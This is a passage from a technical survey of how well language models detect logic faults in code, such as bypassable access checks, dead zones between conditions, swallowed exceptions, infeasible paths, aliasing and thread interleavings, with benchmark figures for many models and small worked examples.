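Access to the repository seems to help far more here than it did with the patches that Ugare and Chandra studied, which makes sense because the check that protects a function is often in another file. Some of the gain may instead come from the reasoning settings, since the model read the excerpts at a low setting and the agents ran with their default settings. Both agents also found the flaw in the token-deletion code.

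These percentages still combine functions that lack a check with functions whose check fails to stop the request. Yang and colleagues found 112 previously unknown flaws with their own tool. Of these, 40 had no check, 41 checked the wrong object, and nine had a check whose failure did not end the request.

A check can also contain an exception that defeats it. In one of the paper's examples, an action is allowed if the caller owns the object *or* the request includes a `force` option. Anyone can add that option, so the ownership check protects nothing. The paper's tool flagged 12 of the 69 vulnerable functions only because an existing check was in the wrong place or users could bypass it this way.

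A smaller experiment comes closest to testing guards separately. Yang and colleagues took 33 repaired functions and changed each one slightly so that the original attack worked again. In 20 the guard required too weak a permission, in four it checked someone other than the caller, and in nine it logged the failure but let the request continue. All the methods gave an answer for 31 of the 33. Of those, the model flagged 14 when it read only the excerpt, 27 in Claude Code and 30 in Codex CLI.

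To tell a working guard from a broken one, a model must flag the altered version without also flagging the proper repair. Claude Code did this in 24 cases and Codex CLI in 23, so each failed in about a quarter of the cases even with the whole repository available. Yang and colleagues do not break these results down by type of change, so it is unclear whether guards that checked the wrong thing were harder to judge than guards that failed to stop the request.

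## Gaps between conditions and unspecified fallbacks

A fallback often gives a result that nobody chose for the inputs that reach it, unlike an override, where somebody chose both results. These faults are easy to miss because each line can be reasonable by itself. To find them, a reader has to work out which inputs the conditions don't cover.

The made-up function below controls a relief valve, which should start to open as the pressure approaches a limit. The limit depends on the phase of operation.

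```
LIMITS = {"START": 40, "RUN": 90}

def relief_valve(phase, pressure):
    valve = "SHUT"
    try:
        limit = LIMITS[phase]
        if limit - 10 < pressure < limit:
            valve = "HALF"
        if pressure > limit:
            valve = "OPEN"
    except KeyError:
        pass
    return valve
```

| phase | pressure | returned | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUN | 50 | SHUT | The default applies, as intended |
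| RUN | 89 | HALF | The first rule matches |
| RUN | 90 | SHUT | Neither rule matches |
| RUN | 91 | OPEN | The second rule matches |
| CLEAN | 91 | SHUT | CLEAN has no limit, and the handler ignores the error |

The function sets the valve to closed by default before it tests anything. This default is sensible at a pressure of 50. At exactly 90, the strict comparisons leave a gap like the heater's, with no `else` to cover it, so the valve closes just as the pressure reaches the limit. Nothing in the code shows that the default is deliberate at 50 but accidental at 90.

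The last row combines two more kinds of fallback. A developer added a CLEAN phase to the list of phases but forgot to give it a limit. Looking up the limit raises an error, and the handler discards it, which programmers call swallowing an exception. The valve then stays shut at any pressure. In both faulty cases, Python would have stopped with an error at the `return` line, but the default makes the code return a wrong answer that looks normal.

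Some compilers, such as Rust's, catch the forgotten phase by rejecting a `match` that omits one of the listed values. But the compiler also accepts a catch-all branch, and any value a developer adds later goes to that branch without a warning.

### Execution that continues past a call

A program can also fall into unintended behaviour because it carries on after a call that the reader took to be the end. One of the reachability programs in the benchmark of Bayer and colleagues contains this function, slightly shortened here:

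```
void f(int n) {
    if (n < 3) return;
    n--;
    f(n);
    ERROR: reach_error();
}
```

The main program calls `f(4)`.

| Step | Active call | Value of n | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f(4) | 4, then 3 | It calls f(3) |
| 2 | f(3) | 3, then 2 | It calls f(2) |
| 3 | f(2) | 2 | It returns at once, because 2 is less than 3 |
| 4 | f(3) | 2 | It resumes after its own call and runs `reach_error()` |

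Ministral 3 8B, a small model from Mistral, classified this program as safe. It correctly determined that the recursion stops once n is below 3, but concluded that execution never reaches the label. Its mistake is at step 4. The `return` in step 3 ends only the innermost call, so f(3) still has a line left to run.

In C, a label only names a place in the code, and execution runs straight through it. The `ERROR:` label may have contributed to the mistake because it looks like the start of a separate block that the program enters only by jumping there. Adding a `return` after the inner call would make the program safe. The access checks that log a failure but let the request continue have the same defect.

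### Undefined or merely unintended

The valve's behaviour at 90 is unintended, but Python defines it completely, so a careful reader can work it out. In C and C++, some fallbacks have no defined result. *Undefined Behavior in C and C++* (Ruohonen and Sierszecki, 2026) describes undefined behaviour as the use of an erroneous construct for which the language imposes no requirements. The standard example is signed integer overflow, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer. The result may wrap around to a negative number, but the compiler may also assume that overflow never happens and delete a check meant to catch it, so the source code alone doesn't determine what the program does.

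Undefined behaviour is common in working software. Ruohonen and Sierszecki used a tool that detects it while carrying out 59 simple tasks on a Linux desktop, and got nearly 11,000 distinct warnings from 32 programs and libraries. Most concerned how C++ looks up an object's methods, rather than arithmetic.

A reader can report an overflow by showing that it can happen, without predicting its result. Bayer and colleagues tested language models on 50 programs with a reachable signed overflow. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the overflow in all 50, and Qwen3-Coder-30B did so in 30%.

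Unsigned integers in C behave differently, because the language requires them to wrap around. Another program in the same benchmark starts from an arbitrary unsigned number and subtracts 2 until it reaches 0. The loop ends if the number is even, but an odd number falls to 1, wraps to 4,294,967,295, which is also odd, and so never reaches 0. C defines every step of this infinite loop, even if the designer meant it to end.

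Mistral Large 3 identified the language's wrapping rule, which causes the fault, but then got the arithmetic wrong and concluded that the loop always ends. It put the wrapped value one too low, at an even number from which the loop would have ended. Its answer then relied on the false claim that repeatedly subtracting 2 from an odd number eventually gives 0.

### Two scores that come close

Code-logic-bench has no metric for fallbacks, but two of its seven metrics are related. Edge case detection is the share of the answer key's edge cases that a model identifies, and Lin and colleagues report a mean of 0.597. Decision boundary clarity is the share of the key's exact conditions that the model states, with a mean of 0.695. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on both, at 0.640 and 0.763.

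A region counts as an edge case if it combines three or more conditions, lies at an exact value, involves an abnormal situation such as a timeout, has a counterintuitive outcome or violates a safety rule. This definition is broad enough to include most of the heater's eight regions, because the override alone needs two conditions and the temperature supplies a third. A model could miss the region that returns HOLD, the only visible sign of the dead zone, and still score about 0.8 by describing all the other edge cases.

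A high boundary score doesn't show that a model has found a gap either. A model could get full marks by copying the heater's four temperature comparisons from the source, yet fail to identify that 60 and 80 satisfy none of them.

The researchers write that models often identify a relevant factor but get the exact comparison wrong, confusing "at least" with "more than" or a threshold of 79 with one of 80. Models also overlook dead zones and indirect triggers, such as a vote among several components. Suppose a reactor shuts down when two of three sensors report overheating, and one sensor is in maintenance mode. If its last reading still counts as a vote for shutdown, a single working sensor can shut the reactor down, though no rule covers that case. The researchers don't report how often the models made each kind of error.

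Some boundaries don't appear in the code as numbers. In a case study on the London Stock Exchange's fees, one tariff charges 0.45 basis points (0.0045%) of a trade's value, with a minimum of 11 pence. The minimum stops mattering at a trade value of £2,444.44, which a reader has to calculate by dividing 0.11 by 0.000045. ImandraX found this boundary, and Lin and colleagues report no attempt by an unaided language model to find it.

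### Small changes to a comparison

Researchers can test boundaries more directly by changing one operator and checking whether a model detects the change. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) examines models' errors in judging whether an altered program still behaves like the original. In 33 of the errors, the alteration replaced a comparison with an overlapping one, such as "more than" instead of "at least". Only four errors involved replacing a comparison with its exact opposite. This fits what Lin and colleagues observed, although the test may have contained more alterations of the first kind.

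In another 32 errors, the model overlooked a constraint that earlier lines had established. Such constraints matter for dead zones too, because the gap in the valve function would be harmless if an earlier line had already rejected a pressure of 90.

Kabir, Islam and Lou (2026), in *STMutants*, made similar changes to 11 programs in Structured Text, a language for industrial controllers. They asked models to write tests for the original programs, then ran the tests on the altered versions. A test can expose a change from "at least" to "more than" only if the value being compared equals the threshold at some point during the test. GPT-5.2's tests exposed 88.9% of 36 altered comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's exposed 80.6%. At least six of the seven that Claude's tests missed were in one program, a sequencer whose errors appear only after several cycles.

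These figures suggest that models from 2025 usually wrote tests for the thresholds. But the figures come from running those tests, so they are weak evidence of whether the models could find a wrong comparison by reading it. They may also be too high, because the researchers counted an alteration as exposed if the altered program's output differed from the output the test expected. A test that expected the wrong output would meet this condition without exposing anything.

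### Can any input reach the gap?

A gap between conditions is a fault only if some permitted input reaches it. In the heater, temperatures of 60 and 80 fail all three conditions, so the path to the fallback is feasible. If the middle condition were `60 <= temp <= 80`, that path would be infeasible and the fallback would never apply. A reader who can't tell these cases apart will either miss dead zones or report ones that don't exist.

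Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, tested this skill on 14 models. The strongest were reasoning models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. In the first task, a model received a complete path through a Python program and had to supply an input that would make the program follow it. The 509 paths averaged 103 branching statements. o4-mini succeeded on 65.6% of the paths, and GPT-4.1, the best model without extended reasoning, succeeded on 46.8%. All the paths were feasible, so the task didn't test whether models could recognise an impossible one.

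The second task used 2,010 paths from 120 programs that can crash by dividing by zero, and the model had to label each path as valid, infeasible or leading to the crash. Qwen3-235B did best, labeling 82.9% correctly. It was the only model to do better than always answering "crash", which would have been right for 71.9% of the paths and would have counted as finding the bug in all 120 programs.

Qwen3-235B recognised only 6.6% of the infeasible paths. DeepSeek-R1 recognised 96.5%, but it mislabelled so many feasible paths that its "infeasible" label was right only 18.4% of the time. No model scored above 0.4 on F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the infeasible paths and raises few false alarms.

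Part of this problem comes from the labels. In one case DeepSeek-R1 correctly found the division by zero, but kept reasoning about the branch after it and changed its answer to infeasible. The prompt defined such a path as a crash, but no input can complete a path that crashes partway, so "infeasible" is also defensible.

Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with only valid and infeasible paths. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the six models they tried, got 60.7% right, while always answering "valid" would have got 54%. The models were close to useless at ruling out infeasible paths, though some could often find an input for a valid one. The result is from 2025 and doesn't show how well current models would do.

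Sometimes the source file doesn't show whether a branch can run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a warning about a seemingly reachable branch in Linux kernel code. One of the conditions for entering the branch calls a helper function that returns true or false depending on a build setting. The setting was off in the version under analysis, so the branch could never run. A model that reads only the function with the warning couldn't know this.

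### Exceptions

*ThrowBench* (2025) tests whether a model can tell that a program will fail, which is only the first step in recognising a swallowed exception. Models read a program and predict which exception it will raise, if any, from a list of options. The best of six open-weight models, Qwen2.5 Coder with 32 billion parameters, reached an F1 score of 38.2%.

That result is from March 2025, and all six models were small, so it is mainly of historical interest. The test also doesn't cover what a program does after the error, which matters most for decision code.

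### Inputs outside the intended range

Designers usually write conditions for the inputs they expect, and other inputs can pass through the same code with strange results. For example, Lin and colleagues report that an earlier version of the payment-netting program described above accepted negative amounts, which broke the rule that netting must never raise the parties' exposure.

For each payment, the program subtracts the amount from the payer's balance and adds it to the receiver's. It has no special case for negative amounts, so it falls back on the same arithmetic. If A pays B −100, A gains 100 and B loses 100, as if B had paid A.

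Whether this breaks the rule depends on how one measures exposure before netting. The check in the paper's appendix can't settle this, because even an ordinary payment fails it. A corrected check could count each payment twice, once for each party. An ordinary payment of 100 then gives an exposure of 200 both before and after netting, so the rule holds. For the payment of −100, the exposure after netting is also 200. If the check adds the signed amounts, the exposure before netting is −200 and the rule fails. If it ignores the signs, the exposure before netting is 200 and the rule holds.

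The calculation doesn't show whether a negative amount is a refund, which the program handles sensibly, or a typing error that it should reject. The version in the appendix rejects negative amounts but accepts a payment of exactly zero, although its documentation requires a positive amount, so the intended boundary is unclear.

The program also accepts NaN ("not a number"), a value of Python's decimal-point number type that can result from an invalid calculation, because Python evaluates "NaN is less than zero" as false. Both parties' balances then become NaN. A reader can find the problem with zero by comparing the documentation with the code, but finding the problem with NaN requires knowing how it behaves in comparisons.

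### Recognising a fallback that nobody intended

A reader can check the netting program's code against its documentation. Often no such documentation exists, and a model then has to infer what the designers intended from code that may itself be wrong.

Models often treat the code as its own specification. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models wrote tests that tended to confirm what a program did instead of what its designers intended. When the models worked from faulty code, the share of faults their tests detected fell from 25% to about 14%. A test written this way for the heater would probably require HOLD at 60 degrees. If someone later closed the gap, the test would fail and make the repair look like a mistake.

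Explicitly asking the model what the developer must have assumed is more promising. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 single functions with known security flaws. They prompted the model to list what each function does, infer the assumption behind each action, judge whether that assumption is reasonable, and work out when it would fail.

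In one example, a login function returns the same error for an unknown email address and a wrong password. No comment or written rule stated why, but the model inferred that the developer wanted to keep attackers from finding out who has an account. The function returns immediately if the address is unknown, but otherwise performs a slow calculation on the password first, so an attacker can still tell the two cases apart by timing the response.

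With this prompt, the model identified and explained 39 of 50 flaws. With its thinking mode on and a more general prompt, it found 34. In 33 of the 39 cases, it no longer reported the flaw when it read the repaired function. But it also reported many other findings, about eight in total for every known flaw it found.

Many of those other findings may also have been real. Liu and Böhme checked the first finding for each function by hand and judged 37 of the 50 to be correct, including 14 flaws they hadn't been looking for. Ten of the 13 false alarms described a case that a caller or another function already handled. In the other three, the function itself prevented the problem.

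These results probably overstate how well the method would work on fallbacks. In security, a model can compare an inferred assumption with widely accepted practice, such as never revealing who has an account, but there is no such practice for what a heater should do at exactly 60 degrees.

The code can still contain clues about whether a fallback was intended. The valve goes from half open to shut to fully open as the pressure rises from 89 to 91, which hardly anyone would want. The heater's HOLD is less obviously wrong, but a deliberate pause would probably cover more than one degree. A model could reasonably point out both and ask whether they are intended. None of the studies described here tests whether models do this, or how often they would question deliberate fallbacks.

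A written requirement makes the task easier. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) tests whether models can tell faulty code from its repaired version. Without guidance, most models did no better than the 25% expected from guessing on both versions. When the prompt included a precise coding rule, Llama-4 judged both versions correctly in 79.1% of pairs. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) gave five models plain-language requirements for ten real bugs but withheld the code. The models' expected results matched the requirements more closely than they matched the faulty programs, though accuracy varied widely between models and bugs.

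Requirements can have gaps too. In an example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), a language model wrote a formal specification for a function that swaps upper and lower case and returns every other character unchanged. The specification allowed any result for some inputs. The verification tool accepted it because no result for those inputs could violate it.

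## Code features that make reading fail

Models misread some programs far more often than others, and researchers have linked the errors to features such as length, nested loops and shared memory. To show that a feature causes errors, researchers have to change only that feature. Most studies instead compare programs with and without it, and these usually differ in other ways too. A long program, for example, tends to have more variables and functions than a short one.

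### Numeric thresholds and the sea-freight question

Conditions are hard to read when they interact. In a code-logic-bench question that tests this, Lin and colleagues asked five models how many distinct routing scenarios a transport machine has for sea freight amid tensions, sanctions or war; the answer key gives 117.

| Model | Answer | Likely calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | Risk levels only | 0.127 |
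| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 | A variation on 3 × 5 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 3 risk levels × 5 kinds of weather | 0.130 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 15 | 3 risk levels × 5 kinds of weather | 0.130 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 3 × 5 × 4 kinds of cargo | 0.146 |

None of the answers took the numeric thresholds into account. When a ship carries hazardous cargo in clear weather to a region under sanctions, with a deadline under 24 hours, the machine switches on emergency routing if the cargo is worth more than 100,000 and leaves it off otherwise. This combination of categories therefore contains at least two scenarios.

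The benchmark turns each count into a score with this formula, where the difference is the gap between the model's count and the key:

score = 1 / (1 + log₂(difference + 1))

GPT-5.2's answer of 3 differs from the key by 114. The base-2 logarithm of 115 is about 6.85, so the score is 1/7.85, or 0.127. Gemini 3 Pro's answer of 60 differs by 57 and scores 0.146. The scores are almost the same, although GPT-5.2's answer is too low by a factor of 39 and Gemini 3 Pro's by a factor of about 2.

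Lin and colleagues chose a logarithm so that errors of an order of magnitude would lower the score more than small ones. But the formula uses the absolute gap between the answer and the key instead of their ratio, so wrong answers get nearly the same score when the key is large. It can even give a worse analysis a higher score. A model that found both the value and the deadline thresholds might multiply 60 by 2 twice to get 240. It would score 0.126, slightly less than GPT-5.2 got for counting only the risk levels.

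The mean counting score across all machines was 0.186, about what a model would get if its count differed from the answer key by 20 every time. Answers without a number scored 0, which lowered the mean, but Lin and colleagues don't report how many there were.

The question also doesn't define a scenario, which was already a problem with the heater's four outputs and eight regions. Python's order of evaluation gives a different count, because Python treats `60 < temp < 80` as two comparisons and skips the second if the first fails. The first comparison fails at 60 degrees and the second fails at 80, so these two temperatures take different paths. That makes five paths through the temperature rules. The override has three: manual off, manual on with a fault, and manual on without one. Multiplying the two gives 15 paths. If the key were 8, a reader who counted all 15 would score 0.25, and one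 who counted only the outputs would score 0.30.

The sea-freight question has the same problem. The machine makes two yes-or-no decisions, whether to approve the route and whether to switch on emergency routing. There are at most four scenarios if each is a different pair of decisions, and 60 if each is a combination of categories. The number 117 depends on how ImandraX splits and merges regions, and the question doesn't include that information.

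So no model could reasonably have been expected to answer 117, and much of the low counting score probably reflects the undefined question. Omitting the thresholds is still a weakness, because they change what the machine does. The air-freight question tests this better because it depends on the same thresholds but has only one correct answer. Three of the four models described earlier eventually reached that answer.

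The coverage score, which averaged 0.490, is also hard to interpret because the lenient scoring rule could allow the grader to compare categories instead of counts. If the grader compares counts, an answer of 60 covers 51% of the key and an answer of 3 covers less than 3%. If it compares categories, an answer that names all three risk levels could earn much more than 3%.

### Longer programs

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer et al., May 2026) gives the clearest figures on how program length affects detection. Qwen3-32B found 90.0% of the violations in programs of up to 25 lines but only 32.1% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Claude Opus 4.7 found 92.0% overall and 77.7% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. For most models, accuracy on programs without a violation hardly changed with length.

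This asymmetry arises because a model can skip half of a safe program and still correctly call it safe, but it can miss a fault by skipping a single line. On programs of 101 to 400 lines, Mistral Large 3 recognised 98.5% of the safe ones and 12.5% of the faulty ones, which is close to what it would score by answering OKAY every time.

Length can't be the only cause, though. Judging from the published averages, Claude Opus 4.7 found about 90% of the violations in programs of 201 to 400 lines, a higher share than in the next shorter group. The effect of length also varies with the property, as the shares of violations found by two models show.

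| Property | Qwen3-32B, all lengths | Qwen3-32B, 101–400 lines | Claude Opus 4.7, all lengths | Claude Opus 4.7, 101–400 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 39.0% | 5.0% | 85.5% | 72.5% |
| Overflow | 52.5% | 10.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reachability | 55.0% | 45.0% | 89.0% | 80.0% |
| Data races | 49.5% | 15.6% | 96.5% | 93.8% |
| Termination | 88.5% | 92.5% | 89.0% | 70.0% |

Qwen3-32B missed nearly all the memory faults and overflows in the longer programs, but it recognised programs that never terminate as well as it did among the shorter ones. Each figure for the longer programs comes from only eight to ten programs, so Claude Opus 4.7's declines amount to at most two programs per property, and Qwen3-32B's three largest declines amount to about three or four programs each.

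The termination study's results are less consistent. Sultan and colleagues divided their programs into three equal groups by length and found that every model scored lower as the programs got longer. Part of this drop probably comes from the point system. A correct "runs forever" earns at most half as many points as a correct "terminates", and the programs that run forever are on average nearly twice as long as the others, so even a perfect reader would probably score lower on the longest programs.

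Sultan and colleagues also report that programs with wrong verdicts tend to be longer. They compare the endless programs that models missed with two separate groups, correct verdicts with a valid witness and correct verdicts without one. The table below combines these two groups, weighted by how often each occurred. Lengths are averages in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

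| Model | Endless, recognised | Endless, missed | Ends, recognised | Ends, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8,100 | 13,492 | 4,422 | 6,607 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,100 | 6,802 | 4,367 | 6,769 |
| CWM | 8,000 | 11,672 | 4,184 | 11,534 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8,800 | 7,040 | 4,529 | 6,451 |
| GPT-4o | 10,600 | 3,887 | 1,334 | 1,595 |

For all five models, the terminating programs wrongly flagged as endless were longer on average than those classified correctly, though only slightly for GPT-4o. But for three of the five, the endless programs they missed were shorter on average than those they identified. GPT-5's missed endless programs were longer on average, but there were so few that a handful of very long ones could explain the average.

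The two studies therefore disagree about which error becomes more common as code gets longer. Sultan and colleagues say that length is only a stand-in for complexity and do not claim it causes the errors. A direct test would add harmless code to a program and check whether the same model still found the fault.

### Pointers and linked data

Two names can refer to the same data, which programmers call *aliasing*. Suppose a controller prepares different settings for a maintenance test:

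```
test_settings = settings
test_settings["limit"] = 200
```

In Python, assigning `settings` to a second name doesn't copy it. Both names refer to the same settings, so raising the limit through the second name also raises it for normal operation. A reader who searches only for changes to `settings` will miss this. Linked lists and trees make the problem harder because their elements refer to one another, and the program can change those references as it runs.

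In the benchmark of Bayer and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 missed more violations of memory safety than of any other property. Claude Opus 4.7 also served as the judge of why all 14 models missed memory violations. It attributed 68% of these misses to an overlooked case, 28% to dismissing a fault that the model had identified, and only 3% to incorrect reasoning. Confusion about pointers therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for the misses. The categories overlap somewhat, though, since a model that overlooks an alias will often overlook a case as a result.

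Linked data structures caused more trouble in NLForge, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 44% of the safe programs that used them. Sultan and colleagues also include linked lists among GPT-5's weaker categories, with a failure rate of 5.9%. But that category has only roughly 16 programs, about 0.7% of the collection, so the rate corresponds to a single failure.

All these results compare different programs. None of the three studies adds an alias to an otherwise unchanged program, so they don't separate the effect of aliasing from whatever else makes memory code difficult. Many of the faults also concern C's rules for requesting and releasing memory, so they don't arise in decision code written in Python.

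### Several threads at once

When two threads run at the same time, their steps can interleave in many ways. With ten steps each, there are 184,756 possibilities. Suppose a warehouse controller checks that one item is left and then assigns it to an order. If two threads both check before either assigns the item, both orders get it. Each thread works correctly alone, so a reader has to think of the particular interleaving that causes the fault.

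GPT-5's errors in the termination study were concentrated in programs with several threads. These make up about 6% of the collection, and Sultan and colleagues report that GPT-5 failed on 15% of them, mostly by raising false alarms. The failure rate was close to zero in the loop, array and recursion categories. Two other categories had higher rates, but they contain very few programs. Sultan and colleagues leave for future work the question of why threads are harder.

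Strong models do very well on a different question about threads, which is whether a program has a data race. In the benchmark by Bayer and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised 96.5% of the programs with a data race and 99.5% of those without one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also recognised 96.5% of the programs with a race, but had somewhat more false alarms.

The difference may arise because a model can find a data race by looking for shared memory that two threads access without protection, without working through every order of steps, whereas it has to rule out every order that could keep a multithreaded program running to confirm that the program always ends. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two studies used different programs and mostly different models.

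Weaker models still miss many races. In four runs, Qwen3-Coder-30B found none of the eight races in programs longer than 100 lines. In about a third of all missed races, the model identified the conflicting accesses but dismissed them. Some models also reported races that did not exist. Of the seven false alarms in the benchmark that described a completely fabricated fault, five were about data races.

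### Loops, recursion and nesting

A loop makes a reader apply the same lines repeatedly with different values, so one arithmetic mistake can affect everything after it. With recursion, the reader must also remember which call is active. In the earlier examples from Bayer and colleagues, Mistral Large 3 got the arithmetic of a loop wrong, and the much smaller Ministral 3 8B lost track of a recursive call. But GPT-5's low failure rates suggest that ordinary loops and recursion are no longer a serious obstacle for the strongest models, though large programs with deeply nested code are harder.

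*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict the final value of every variable in a program. The programs fell into three groups: those written by people, those translated by a language model from contest solutions, and those produced by an automatic generator. The table gives median program sizes and the share of programs for which each model got every value right.

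| Group | Lines | Depth of nested loops | Steps executed | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 19 | 1 | 20 | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| Translated | 106 | 1 | 180 | 94% | 91% | 82% |
| Generated | 794 | 6 | 190 | 57% | 73% | 16% |

The number of execution steps can't explain the worst results, because the translated and generated programs run for almost the same number of steps. A typical generated program has 794 lines but executes only about 190 steps, so most of its code never runs. The model has to find the code that does run among deeply nested branches and follow variables that depend on each other in thousands of places. Thimmaiah and colleagues used a regression to look for causes. Nesting and branching mattered most in the programs written by people, while size and data flow mattered most in the other two groups. These results are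 correlations, and few engineers would write code like the generated programs.

Models show a similar decline on code from real projects. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) sorted Python problems into two levels of complexity using nine measures, including nesting, calls to outside libraries and the number of variables, and tested ten models on 500 problems. Average performance fell by 36% from the simpler to the more complex problems when models predicted a function's output, and by 49% when they predicted which branches it would take. Nested loops and conditions caused the most trouble in every task.

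However, the complex problems all came from real projects, while the simpler group included all the exercises from older benchmarks, so the groups differ in much more than nesting. The exercises are also better known, so models are more likely to have seen them in training.

To find a fault, a reader has to predict what a program does with a given input and also work backwards from a dangerous line to an input that reaches it. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) tested both skills on 445 Python programs. For the heater, the first task would be to list the lines that run at 55 degrees with manual off. The second would be to change that input so that the line setting OFF also runs, for example by raising the temperature to 81.

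The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the 13 models, with one attempt per task. The sources appear in order of increasing complexity.

| Source of the programs | Number | All executed lines right | Target branch reached | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CruxEval | 298 | 91.9% | 94.3% | 87.6% |
| HumanEval | 100 | 83.0% | 84.0% | 69.0% |
| PythonSaga | 47 | 59.6% | 91.5% | 55.3% |

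Hasanov and colleagues emphasise that joint success falls as complexity rises. For Claude Sonnet 4, nearly all of the drop on the hardest programs comes from listing the executed lines, where one wrong line counts as a failure. The model could still find an input for the target branch in 91.5% of those programs, which is the skill it needs for a counterexample. GPT-5 Mini showed the same pattern, listing the lines correctly in 36.2% of the programs and finding an input for the branch in 83.0%.

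In a smaller test on 42 of the simplest programs, the models reached branches that lead to a lot of new code more often than branches that add very little, which are often early exits. GPT-5 Mini reached 85.7% of the first kind and 76.2% of the second, while Grok-4 Reasoning reached 97.6% and 85.7%. An early exit often requires a very specific input, much like a guard clause or a dead zone. The gaps amount to only four or five programs, and Grok-4 Reasoning showed no gap on programs from HumanEval.

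The models always had to propose an input, so the test doesn't measure whether they could recognise a branch that no input can reach. Models did very badly at recognising such branches in the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues.

### Code outside the prompt

A model that reads only one function has to guess what the other functions called in it will do. If the guess is wrong, the model can correctly trace all the code it sees and still reach the wrong verdict, as in the Django case, where it wrongly assumed that `format()` was Python's built-in function.

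The best measurement comes from the access-control study by Yang and colleagues, where DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash flagged about twice as many vulnerable functions when it could search the repository. Both conditions used the same functions, so this is better evidence than a comparison between different programs, even though the reasoning settings also differed.

Liu and colleagues gave models the code of the project's own functions that the program called, but the chains of calls were still longer in the problems that models got wrong than in those they got right. Supplying the code of called functions therefore doesn't remove the difficulty, because the model still has to track values from one function to the next. Functions with long call chains may also be harder in other ways.

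Library functions are a related problem because their code is rarely in the prompt, so the model has to rely on what it learned about them in training. Hasanov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes confused two Python functions for dividing text, `split()` and `splitlines()`. If a text consists of "a" followed by a line break, `split("\n")` returns "a" and an empty string, while `splitlines()` returns only "a". A program that checks the number of parts can therefore take a different branch depending on which function it uses. In some of these cases, the model predicted the executed lines correctly but couldn't find an input for the other branch.

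Sometimes the correct verdict depends on information outside the source code. Bayer and colleagues first tried a collection of about 1,000 small C programs that come with a verification tool. For some programs, the verdict depended on the tool's command-line options, which the models never received. For others, it depended on the compiler or the interpretation of the C standard. Removing the unsuitable programs left only 179. A benchmark that kept such cases would count reasonable answers as errors.

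### Names and comments

Names and comments can help a reader understand code, but nothing forces them to be accurate. A variable called `safe_limit` may hold a dangerous value, and a comment may describe an earlier version of the code. If models relied heavily on names, replacing those names with meaningless ones should make the models less accurate.

Sultan and colleagues report that renaming functions and variables did not reduce accuracy on a separate set of termination problems. This is a controlled comparison, since renaming leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, but it doesn't cover the SV-COMP programs in their main study. Similarly, when Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced meaningful variable names with random strings in the programs written by people, GPT-5-mini still predicted every final value correctly.

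Misleading names are more dangerous than meaningless ones. A model has to read the code to learn what a variable called `qz7` is for, but a variable called `fault_cleared` that is true while a fault is active suggests a wrong answer. Neither study tested this. Bayer and colleagues deleted all comments, so misleading comments could not affect their results. In the cache example from the work on VERA, a model relied on an outdated comment and placed the fault too early. This one example shows that such errors occur, but not how often.

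### Familiar symbols with new meanings

Thimmaiah and colleagues tested misleading symbols by changing the operators of a small C-like language. They gave each model a program and formal rules defining what every operator does. In one version, pairs of familiar operators swapped meanings, so that `+` subtracted and `<` meant "greater than". In another, the operators and keywords were replaced with rare characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, whose meanings were given only in the rules.

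If `<` and `>` swapped meanings in the heater code, 55 degrees with manual off would give OFF instead of HEAT. The condition `temp < 60` would be false because 55 is not greater than 60, and `temp > 80` would be true because 55 is less than 80. A model that ignored the swap would answer HEAT.

The table gives the share of correct final values for the short programs written by people.

| Model | Normal operators | Unfamiliar symbols | Exchanged meanings |
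|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 82% | 71% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 93% | 72% | 21% |

Most models did better with a symbol they had never seen than with a familiar one given a new meaning. They apparently relied on the symbol's usual meaning, even though the prompt included the new definition. Trouble with the formal notation is unlikely to be the cause, because most models matched the rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly in a separate test.

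The notation used for the rules also mattered. Switching to a notation that breaks each calculation into smaller steps lowered QwQ-32B's score with exchanged operator meanings from 71% to 7%, but raised o3-mini's from 41% to 63%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 97% in both notations on short programs. On the large generated programs, its score in the first notation fell from 69% with normal operators to 26% with exchanged meanings.

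Models may fail these tasks because they forget the new rules during long calculations. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues therefore asked for a much shorter answer in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (October 2026). The model had to determine whether a program runs successfully or stops with an error and, if it stops, name the violated rule. They made five faulty versions of each of 491 valid programs, with errors such as dividing by zero or using a variable before declaring it.

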